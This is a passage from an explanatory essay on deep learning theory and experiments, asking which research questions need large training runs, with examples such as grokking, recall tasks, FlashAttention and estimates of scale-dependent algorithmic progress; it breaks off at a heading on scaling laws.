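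Several groups had already studied an infinite-width limit in which features do change. In a two-layer network, dividing the summed output of the neurons by the square root of the width makes training lazy as the width goes to infinity. Dividing by the width itself makes the starting output vanish in the limit, so the weights have to move substantially to produce an answer. This second scaling gives the mean-field limit, which follows the distribution of neurons instead of each one. In this limit, training a two-layer network provably reaches the best possible loss if the starting weights are diverse enough. Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on 100-dimensional inputs, with correct answers generated by three neurons. As the network grew wider, the lazy version generalised poorly, while the mean-field version's error stayed near zero.

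Later work extended the feature-learning limit to deeper networks and produced the maximal update parameterization, a rule for adjusting training settings as width grows. There are also two limits as depth grows, depending on whether each layer's contribution shrinks as 1/depth or as 1/√depth. Transformers reach different solutions in the two limits, and Simon and colleagues say it is unclear which limit matters more.

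Theorists who use such limits generally believe that a practical network is a rough approximation to an infinite one, much as the grid in a weather model approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. It would be false if finite size had some general benefit that nothing else could provide. The approximation has at least become more plausible as models have grown. Imbue (2026), an AI company that funded the retreat where the paper began, makes this point in its summary of an interview with the two lead authors and gives 10,000 neurons as a width at which the infinite limit is a useful guide.

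### The edge of stability

The results so far began with mathematics, but this one began with a measurement. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss surface in the direction where it curves most. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature c and a learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. Suppose that η = 0.01:

- At a curvature of 190 the factor is −0.9, so the weights overshoot the bottom each time but get closer.
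- At a curvature of 210 the factor is −1.1, so the swings grow, reaching 117 times their original size after 50 steps.

The boundary is at 2/η, which is 200 here, and textbooks advise keeping the curvature below it. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found in its experiments that the sharpness, or maximum curvature, instead rose steadily until it reached about 2/η and then hovered there. The loss began to fluctuate but kept falling over the long run. When the researchers cut the learning rate, the sharpness started to rise again and stopped near the new, higher boundary.

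Simon and colleagues describe how later theorists explained this. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the weights swing back and forth across the valley by growing amounts. Because a real loss surface is not an exact bowl, its third derivatives turn large swings into a drift towards flatter ground. The sharpness falls back below 2/η, the swings die down, and the sharpness starts to rise again. A 2025 analysis found that, with the swings averaged out, the weights follow a smooth path, as if the loss included a penalty on curvature. Its predictions closely matched the training of realistic networks for several optimisers.

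Complete proofs cover much simpler cases. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a small function with the same behaviour and proves that training from a large region of starting points ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. Mathematicians are still developing the general theory. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), for instance, applies the mathematics of systems whose behaviour changes abruptly when a setting crosses a threshold.

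Image classifiers on CIFAR-10 were enough to establish the basic pattern. The clearest results are for full-batch training, where every step uses the entire dataset, but developers of large models use a small random batch for each step. Theorists also cannot yet explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in nonlinear networks, or why flatter solutions sometimes work better on new data.

### Solvable nonlinear models

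Deep linear networks can represent only linear functions, although they learn in a realistically complicated way. Linearised networks can represent complicated functions, but their learning is unrealistically simple. Multi-index models are one of the main attempts to avoid both limitations with a model that theorists can still solve. In these models, the inputs are random vectors with many coordinates, but the correct output depends on only a few directions in the input space, which the network has to learn.

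In a close relative of these models, each input has d coordinates, all equal to +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. With d = 1,000 there are 499,500 possible pairs. A fixed kernel that treats all coordinates alike has to allow for every pair, so the number of examples it needs grows roughly as d². A network that learns features can strengthen the weights on the two relevant coordinates and ignore the rest. Theorists have proved that neural networks need fewer examples than kernel methods for several families of targets like this.

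The proofs depend on narrow assumptions. *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, a set of New York University lecture slides by Telgarsky, reviews what theorists have established, including a 2024 proof by Margalit Glasgow for the two-coordinate problem. The proof covers a two-layer network trained by ordinary small-batch stochastic gradient descent, but it fails if the network starts from standard weights or if the answer is the product of three coordinates. Telgarsky lists as unsolved how many examples feature learning saves in practical deep networks and transformers.

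Experiments in this area are tiny. One of the networks that Chizat and colleagues trained on their three-neuron problem had about 5,000 weights and 1,000 training examples, few enough to run on a laptop. Other solvable models isolate attention, memorisation or modular arithmetic. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each covers only part of nonlinear learning and that no known framework unites them. Natural language is also very different from random vectors with a few important directions, so solving these models completely wouldn't be enough to determine what structure real data have.

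### The dispute over theory's usefulness

Critics of the field say that theory follows practice. Researchers have been trying to explain neural networks for decades, while engineers have built very capable ones by trial and error. Telgarsky partly agrees, listing the analysis of existing methods as one role for theory and adding, "Accept being left behind." Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that it has given theorists many more regularities to explain, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics. This is a good reason for patience, but in giving it they concede that theory has mostly come second.

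In one exception, Saxe and colleagues used their equations to predict that starting each layer with a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the lengths of vectors, would keep the number of training steps from growing with depth. Their experiments confirmed this, but the benefit was modest for networks of around six layers, the depth then common in large applications.

The complaint that theorists study unrealistic settings is stronger, because the history of the NTK supports it. The NTK theorems were correct, but they described a regime in which standard networks perform badly. Simon and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a first-principles account of a whole language model soon. They hope instead for "local theories" of particular parts, such as how to set the learning rate as width grows. Imbue's interview transcript compares this project to physics, and attempts to interpret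 a trained network's internal circuits to biology. The analogy is reasonable, since biologists don't derive organisms from particle physics. But physicists had to make many accurate predictions before anyone relied on their theories, and learning theorists have made relatively few about realistic networks.

Theory has also had little effect on daily practice. Simon and colleagues say so in their introduction, and *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics* (2025) describes the field's successes as "notable but few". The successes that Simon and colleagues cite in response include rules for scaling training settings, methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, and theoretically motivated optimisers such as Muon.

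It is hard to know how much credit theory deserves for these methods. An engineer could find a good scaling rule by experiment, or from a rough calculation on a toy network, without the full theory. Muon is an even weaker example of theory's contribution, because Simon and colleagues also list as an open problem why it and similar optimisers beat simpler ones. Theory led researchers to try Muon, and speedruns and large training runs showed that it worked.

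Some critics want a different kind of theory. In an earlier exchange with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, the researcher Ali Rahimi wrote that mathematics for its own sake would not help. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he asked instead for "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would let people share what they had learned. Simon and colleagues give newcomers very similar advice. They recommend frequent experiments and value insight over technical difficulty, but warn that conferences tend to reward the opposite.

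### When a theory needs a large run

Some theoretical questions can be answered without a training run. Telgarsky mentions results on what a transformer can compute, including one that 2 + log₂ k layers (rounded up) are enough to follow a chain of k references through a text. Six layers can therefore handle a chain of 16. This result is about the architecture and does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

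Other questions need only modest experiments, and Telgarsky suggests that theorists should routinely ask whether to spend $1,000 on an experiment or work on a proof. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumed for H100s, $1,000 buys roughly 330 to 670 chip-hours. Running at a third of top speed, the chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁰ to 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time, which is ten to twenty times the compute used in the original Transformer experiments. Most of the work in this section is therefore limited by researchers' time and skill.

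Testing a theory requires a large run when its predictions differ from those of rival theories only at large scale. Predictions about infinitely wide networks take fairly little compute to test, since a researcher can train networks of increasing width and see whether they approach the predicted limit. A theory of scaling laws is harder to test. It should predict how fast loss falls as compute grows, which nobody can yet do reliably from first principles in realistic settings. A serious test would compare the prediction with runs of many sizes, including large ones, though theorists could use losses that developers have already published. The discovery that large models trained in different ways develop similar internal representations also depended on large models, but researchers can study existing ones without training their own. If a theorist claims that a new rule will save compute in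 a frontier-scale run, a developer will want to see it work in a fairly large model first.

The aims of learning mechanics may make it more dependent on such tests. Simon and colleagues want to explain the simple behaviour that emerges in large networks, so they expect their theory to break down in many small or artificial settings. If they are right, critics could not refute the theory by showing that it fails in a tiny network, and would need larger runs.

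## Experiments on small models and on finished models

Theorists who want to check a prediction usually train a small network. Many experimenters work at the same scale without a theory to test, because some questions can be settled with a small network trained on an artificial task but not with a language model trained on web text. Others study models that somebody else has trained, or rewrite code so that the same computation runs faster. None of this research needs its own large training run, though some of it depends on other people's.

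### Grokking in modular arithmetic

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round to zero at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 is 7. Much of this research began with *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in missing entries in tables such as division modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, which gave the network no information about the number's size or order.

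The network was trained on half the table and got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about 100,000 steps and approached full accuracy only near a million. This is called grokking, a pattern in which a network memorises its examples first and learns the general rule much later.

Training for a million steps on batches of 512 five-token equations takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. An H100 at top speed would need six seconds. Real runs take much longer because such a small network leaves most of the chip idle, but one chip is still enough.

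The task isolates generalisation because the experimenter knows the rule, the data contain no errors and every missing entry has one right answer. The experimenter can also easily vary one condition at a time. Using a similar table built from permutations, Power and colleagues found that when training data were scarce, removing another 1% of the table made generalisation take 40% to 50% longer.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and found that it turns each number into angles on a circle, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer c by roughly this sum:

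score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For a = 100 and b = 20, the right answer is c = 7. There every angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. The other frequencies matter because one alone leaves near-ties:

- With k = 14 alone, 7 scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998.
- With all five frequencies weighted equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores only 1.4.

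When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. They then measured how much of the circular method was in place at each point in training. The method had developed gradually during the long plateau, and test accuracy jumped only when weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, removed the memorised answers.

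*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes an explanation in which memorising and generalising circuits compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule loses it after further training on too little data.

The training run in this kind of research is trivial, but the analysis may be difficult. Earlier researchers had examined networks trained on modular multiplication, found activity spread over all frequencies, and concluded that these networks used a different and messier method. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a network on multiplication modulo 113. The network memorised its examples by step 500 and generalised between steps 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then relabelled each number by its discrete logarithm, the exponent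 to which 3 must be raised to produce it modulo 113. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, so in the new order the network was doing addition on a circle, with only four important frequencies. Of its 512 neurons, 496 responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in the old order.

Power and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is equivalent to addition once the numbers are relabelled. This observation was in print for four years before it was used, and using it did not require a more powerful chip.

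Grokking depends heavily on the set-up, which is the main weakness of experiments on it. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 networks trained on modular multiplication grokked, but none of those trained on sparse parity did, a task where the answer depends on a few bits of the input. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had earlier produced grokking with images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Grokking is not limited to arithmetic, but a researcher who sees it in a toy network cannot assume that a language model goes through the same stages.

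### Recall tasks and rival architectures

Researchers use many synthetic tasks to compare architectures. In associative recall, a model reads a list of pairs, such as K 4 R 9 B 2, and must answer 9 when it sees R again. The pairs are chosen at random for each sequence, so the model cannot store the answers in its weights and has to use what it has just read.

This ability matters because transformers and their alternatives store text differently. A transformer keeps a record of every token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Recurrent models, including Mamba and forms of linear attention, compress everything into a state of fixed size. They therefore need less compute to process long texts, but may lose details.

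*Zoology* (2023) introduced the harder version now in common use, which has about 8,000 symbols and several questions per sequence. The researchers had first pretrained 17 language models and found that recall explained 82% of the gap between those with attention and those without. An attention model with 70 million parameters was better at recall than an attention-free model with 1.4 billion.

*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) showed that such comparisons can easily go wrong. Earlier experiments had tried only a few learning rates. Transformers worked at nearly all of them, but Mamba learned the task only within a narrow range that those experiments had missed. With a finer search, Mamba could solve long sequences that it had seemed unable to handle. The study took more than 3,000 runs and about 20,000 GPU-hours. Each run averaged under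 seven GPU-hours, but the whole study would have taken a single GPU more than two years.

Even this correction may not apply generally. In *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), recurrent models of the same broad family performed well across a wide range of learning rates on a recall task, while some mixtures of recurrent and attention layers were sensitive to the learning rate. Small experiments take little compute, so researchers can check each other's tuning, and these results suggest that they need to.

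A recall task can also measure a model's capacity precisely. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained models of 0.27 to 4.4 million parameters and varied the size of the state separately from the number of parameters. Recall depended mainly on state size. A state of S numbers could hold about S/32 pairs with a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, and about S/36 with 32,768. They predicted that one layer of the size used in their language models would hold roughly 3,600 pairs. They then trained layers of that size in two architectures on sequences of 4,096 pairs, and these recalled 3,442 and 3,018 pairs.

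Lindqvist and Orvieto trained language models of about 340 million parameters on ordinary web text. The linear-attention model they tested did not reliably learn to copy from earlier text in its input, although a comparable transformer did. Only 1.7% of the tokens in their text sample clearly required recall, so the models got little training in it. Repeating sentences and giving more weight to tokens that depend on distant context improved recall but slightly worsened general language modelling.

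Synthetic tasks often have this limitation. They measure what an architecture can learn when the data require one ability, but ordinary text may require that ability too rarely for the architecture to learn it.

### Allen-Zhu's artificial curriculum

The researcher Zeyuan Allen-Zhu has taken this approach further by building a set of tasks that each train and test one ability. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, used five:

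| Task | Ability | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Depth of reasoning | Follow a chain of links between random names |
| Brevo | Breadth of reasoning | List everything an item depends on, in a workable order |
| Capo | Storing knowledge | Remember facts about invented people after 100 exposures |
| Mano | Using stored knowledge | Work out nested sums modulo 23 |
| Lano | Structure of language | Produce sequences that obey an invented grammar |

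In Depo, the links might be A→C, C→B, B→D and D→A. Starting from B, three steps lead to D, then A, then C. The model must answer without writing down the intermediate steps, because writing them down would reduce the problem to a series of simple lookups. The names are random, so general knowledge doesn't help. Allen-Zhu could make the reasoning deeper by increasing the number of steps and changing nothing else.

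Most of the models had 8 or 12 layers, and the largest of these were about the size of the smallest GPT-2. They were still large enough to show big differences between architectures. A standard transformer trained on chains of up to eight links scored close to zero at four links. Allen-Zhu then added "Canon layers", which mix a little of the previous three tokens into each token's representation. These layers added about 0.5% more parameters, and the model then scored above 50% at eight links.

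The same comparison on web text was much less informative. Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a common size for university research, and found that changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data could move accuracy by two to four percentage points. Canon layers gave the standard transformer no clear benefit at that scale. The comparison also could not rank the architectures on two-step reasoning, because they were all guessing even on a very simple question that gave Ann's birth year, said Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and asked when Bob was born.

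Larger runs helped with the first problem but not the second. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports training 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each. Several predictions from the small-model experiments held up, including the benefit of Canon layers. But no model could reliably answer the birth-year question. The largest transformers were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when the statements were mixed with unrelated text.

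A run of that size takes about 40,000 GPU-hours and costs roughly $100,000, while a run on the synthetic tasks takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours. Allen-Zhu therefore argues that researchers should use small synthetic tasks to judge architectures on abilities that large runs barely develop.

The argument is persuasive for measurement, but if models trained on real text all fail at multi-step reasoning, researchers cannot use them to confirm the small models' ranking on it. The tasks also reflect one person's view of which abilities make up language use, so a design could do well on all five and still be poor at an ability they leave out. Allen-Zhu notes that every model had the same limited training budget, so a low score means that an architecture learns a skill slowly and does not prove that it could never learn it.

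### Reinforcement learning in small environments

Reinforcement learning is used in post-training, but it can also teach a program, called an agent, to earn rewards in a simulated environment. Small environments let researchers repeat an experiment many times, which they need to do because results vary widely between runs. Researchers have used them to study whether networks can keep learning indefinitely. Training on a stream of changing data is called continual learning. Loss of plasticity is the gradual decline of a network's ability to learn new things, as distinct from forgetting old ones.

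The best-known demonstration is by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They first gave image classifiers thousands of small tasks in sequence, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th, although the tasks had not become harder, the networks did little better than a simple linear classifier, and some did worse.

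Dohare and colleagues then trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. A standard algorithm worked until the first change and then did worse and worse. Most of the network's neurons had stopped responding. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny proportion of little-used neurons to random values at each step. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, it largely preserved the robot's ability to adapt.

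They averaged some of these results over 100 runs, and estimated that a systematic study takes 1,000 to 10,000 times the compute of training one network. Such a study was practical only because the networks were small. They wrote that it would have been impossible on large language models, because a single run costs millions of dollars.

Later work has asked when the problem matters. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, added random noise to three simulated walking and running tasks. They defined plasticity as the share of the loss on a fresh test problem that a network can remove in a fixed number of steps:

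plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

A network that cuts the loss from 0.5 to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8. Each agent trained for a million steps, with five repeats per setting. Resetting the whole network every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and its average advantage grew as the agent's observations became noisier. In the hardest conditions, however, agents failed mainly because their estimates of future reward grew out of control.

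The obvious objection to this research is that the environments are artificial. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) criticises the usual abrupt switching between tasks, and reports that networks can stay plastic when conditions change gradually. This weakens the case that every continually trained system will lose plasticity, but doesn't remove it, because the performance of Dohare and colleagues' robot also collapsed when they kept the friction constant. An agent's data change as its behaviour changes, even when its environment stays the same.

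### Research on finished models

Other researchers begin with a model that is already trained. Somebody must have paid for the large run, but a person who downloads the result does not have to pay again. The difference in compute can be enormous. Allen-Zhu tested the 8-billion-parameter models by hiding five statements about people's birth years in 2,000 tokens of unrelated text and asking for one of the years. At two FLOP per parameter per token for predictions, 1,000 such questions come to:

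2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 2,000 × 1,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

One H100 at top speed could do this computation in about half a minute. Training the model took about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, 1.5 million times as much.

The test also exposed a serious weakness in one recurrent model that standard benchmarks had missed. The model averaged 67.9 on 13 of those benchmarks, and a transformer with Canon layers averaged 67.1. On the birth years, however, the recurrent model was right 68.2% of the time and the transformer 98.2%. The evaluation was cleverly designed and used a negligible amount of extra compute.

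Evaluation and prompting are closely related, because the wording of a question affects how much of a model's ability shows up. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the answers in a set of reading passages and checked whether models gave the new answer. With the original question, their transformer did so 16.4% of the time and a linear-attention model 14.4%. When they replaced the question with the four words that came just before the answer in the passage, the scores rose to 73.8% and 60.3% without any change to the models' weights. The gap between the models grew from 2 points to 13.5. Someone who had tried only the first prompt would have concluded that the two models used the passage almost equally well.

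Inference-time methods spend more compute on each answer. One method is to let the model write out intermediate steps. Finding Bob's birth year becomes two easy lookups if the model first writes down who was born in the same year as Bob, and every model in Allen-Zhu's study could do single lookups almost perfectly when there was no distracting text. Another method is to sample many answers. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Sampling ten answers takes ten times the compute, and it helps only if a right answer can be recognised.

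Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a task in steps. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers from leading AI companies. One named prompting and scaffolding as areas where plentiful labour could find better methods. The paper's interview summary also describes fine-tuning as limited more by talent than by compute. These claims are plausible, but the evidence is thin. The claim about scaffolding also becomes less true as tasks get longer, because each test of a scaffold that lets a model work for hours takes hours of model time, and a fair comparison takes many tests.

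Light fine-tuning changes a finished model slightly. In LoRA, a popular method, the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts only a small correction to each matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Findings differ somewhat on how much such training can add. Allen-Zhu cites earlier experiments in which a small model, pretrained only on error-free solutions to maths problems, could not learn to correct mistakes afterwards with LoRA. Training all the weights worked only if it went on for about as long as pretraining. But Lindqvist and Orvieto's linear-attention model learned to copy long passages accurately after fine-tuning on copying. This may be because copying is a much simpler skill and the architecture already had the capacity for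 it. If light fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities that pretraining has prepared, research that relies on it will keep needing better pretrained models from somebody else.

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained network produces its answers, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition. This is much harder in a language model, because nobody knows the right description in advance. Competent researchers can misread even a simple network, as they did with the multiplication networks, which had one layer and did elementary arithmetic.

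Studying the internals of a large model also takes substantial hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills 2,000 gigabytes, so just loading it takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Recording its activity takes more storage. If we keep one vector per layer, even an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of width 4,096 produces 131,072 numbers per token. At two bytes each, the numbers for a billion tokens would fill about 260 terabytes. When a company offers a model only over the internet, outsiders can study its answers but not its weights.

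All this research is limited because it starts after the training run is over. A researcher can find that a model is bad at recall, but someone has to train another model to learn whether different data would have prevented this. The findings can also go out of date quickly. For example, a scaffold that makes up for one model's poor memory may be useless with the next model.

### FlashAttention and other exact speed-ups

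Some engineering research changes neither the model nor its training, and only makes the same calculation run faster. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the standard example. In an attention layer, each token gets a score s for every token it can look at, and the output is an average of those tokens' values v, weighted by eˢ:

output = Σ eˢv / Σ eˢ

The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and for a text of 4,096 tokens each head produces 16.8 million scores, which take up 34 megabytes at two bytes each. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces about 34 gigabytes of scores for a single text. The older method wrote these scores to the chip's main memory and read them back for the next step, so the chip spent much of its time waiting for the transfers.

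Chips also have much faster memory next to their processors, but only a few hundred kilobytes per processor. FlashAttention splits the scores into blocks that fit there and throws each block away after use. The average still needs a total over all the scores, so FlashAttention keeps three running quantities: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the weights (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values (u). It computes all weights relative to m to avoid enormous numbers, and rescales the earlier sums whenever a larger score turns up.

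Suppose that the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 0, the values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each block holds two of them:

| After | m | ℓ | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 2 | e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368 | 10e⁻¹ + 20 = 23.68 |
| Second block | 3 | 1.368e⁻¹ + 1 + e⁻³ = 1.553 | 23.68e⁻¹ + 30 + 40e⁻³ = 40.70 |

The output is 40.70/1.553 = 26.21, exactly what we get by using all four scores at once. When the chip later works out the weight adjustments, it recalculates the scores instead of fetching them. FlashAttention therefore does more arithmetic than the older method, but it is faster because it moves much less data.

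As with ZeRO, developers can test this without training a model to the end. They only need to check that the new code gives the same outputs and gradients as the old code, which Barnett notes takes a fairly small number of forward and backward passes. In practice the results differ by tiny rounding errors, because the additions happen in a different order, so a careful developer compares both versions with a high-precision calculation. A longer run can still be worthwhile to catch rare bugs.

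Linear attention saves time by multiplying the matrices in a different order, which is possible only after removing the exponential from the attention formula. This produces a different model rather than an exact speed-up, so researchers have had to train many such models to find out how well they recall information.

Exact speed-ups can also make a good idea practical when its first version is slow. Allen-Zhu's original code for Canon layers made the forward pass 12.4% slower and the backward pass 14.1% slower. A later version merged each Canon layer with a neighbouring operation, which avoids some memory reads and writes. The layers then added only 2.1% to 3.3% to the time per step, even compared with highly optimised code. Such work needs the right chip and a skilled programmer, and often has to be redone when a new chip comes out. If the speed-up concerns communication between chips,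 as with ZeRO, testing it also requires many chips at once.

If a run already uses a share x of its chips' top speed, better code can make it at most 1/x times faster. The Olmo 3 run used a little under a third, so its limit was just over three times faster. Speeding up one component achieves less. If attention takes 30% of each step and becomes three times faster, the step still takes 80% of the original time, so the run becomes 1.25 times faster.

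A method that gets the same result from fewer operations can beat this limit, and so can a chip with a higher top speed. Less precise arithmetic also raises the top speed, but it changes the results slightly, so developers have to check that training still works. Without such changes, each improvement leaves less room for the next. Going from 50% to 75% of top speed makes training 1.5 times faster, and after that even perfect code could make it only a third faster.

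## Research that needs large training runs

FlashAttention leaves the results of training unchanged, so a developer who has checked it on a small model can rely on it in a large one. Most new methods change the results, and one that helps a small model may help a large one much more, much less or not at all. Some problems also appear only in large models. Researchers need a large run when the answer depends on scale and they can't reliably predict it from smaller runs.

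### Gains that grow with compute

A scale-invariant improvement has about the same compute-equivalent gain in small and large runs, while the gain from a scale-dependent improvement changes with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to estimate how much past progress in pretraining came from each kind. An earlier study estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

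Researchers began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest reduction in compute, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that rescales the numbers inside the network. A newer optimiser gave a factor of 1.67, a better way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44, and a newer nonlinear function gave 1.17.

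Multiplying the separate gains also overstated the total. Their product, including the gain from switching to a transformer, implied that a modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM (long short-term memory network, an older kind of recurrent network), but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components work better together, so removing one does more harm than its absence did in the older design. Even with generous allowances for better data, tokenisation and mixture-of-experts models, the total gain at this scale was about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

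They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. After subtracting 1.9 from the loss, for the unpredictability of text that no model can remove, they fitted a curve to each family, where C is training compute:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. At equal loss, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is now the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the ratio by about 2.4. The ratio was 7.9 at a remaining loss of 3.4 and 29 at a remaining loss of 2.5.

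Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets, gives a total gain of 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two changes are scale-dependent and together make up 88%. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade's algorithmic progress might have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give for chips.

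All of this depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. No run reached 10¹⁸ FLOP, yet the main result concerns models trained with about 65,000 times as much compute as the largest run. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP and estimated a total gain of more than 20,000 times. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curves pinned to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in each case. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap.

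The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, or 576 GPU-hours. Checking whether the curves stay straight for larger models would take far more computation, and few developers would pay to train an enormous LSTM.

Scale dependence may also be more common than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, which grew with compute. Their estimates differ, with one at 7 times for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20 times for only 10²⁰ FLOP.

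### Whether the largest advances needed large runs

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known methods into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" ones in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. From published results, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models, and classed both as compute-dependent. They also ran tests on cut-down versions of GPT-2. In the post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, team member Josephson (2025) gives their size as about 165 million parameters, but the paper now reports two models, of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

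| Method | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three combined | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

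Josephson rounds the combined gain to 3.5 times, compared with the 10 to 50 times available from compute-dependent methods, which account for "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain. Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

The tests only weakly support this. The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so these methods depended on scale too. One entry also looks wrong. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. The team did not test the Transformer or mixture-of-experts models, which matter most to the claim.

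Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention all came out of experiments of roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP. Barnett's estimate for the Transformer is close to this, at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Greenblatt's main point was that a gain can vary with scale and still be predictable. If it grows along a regular curve, a few small runs may be enough to estimate that curve, and careful measurement could in principle identify a method that performs worse than the alternatives at small scale but better at large scale.

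Multi-query attention, for example, lets all the attention heads in a layer share one set of stored data about earlier tokens. With eight heads, this cuts the stored data to an eighth, and researchers can calculate the saving in a larger model without training one. Greenblatt conceded that newer methods used inside the companies may be much harder to predict.

Josephson answered a similar objection by saying that experiments leading laboratories call small may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is true of current practice, but it doesn't support the claim about development, because the Transformer needed only eight much weaker chips. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the most important methods help most in large runs. How far in advance researchers can predict this depends on how they extrapolate.

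### The Kaplan law and the Chinchilla correction

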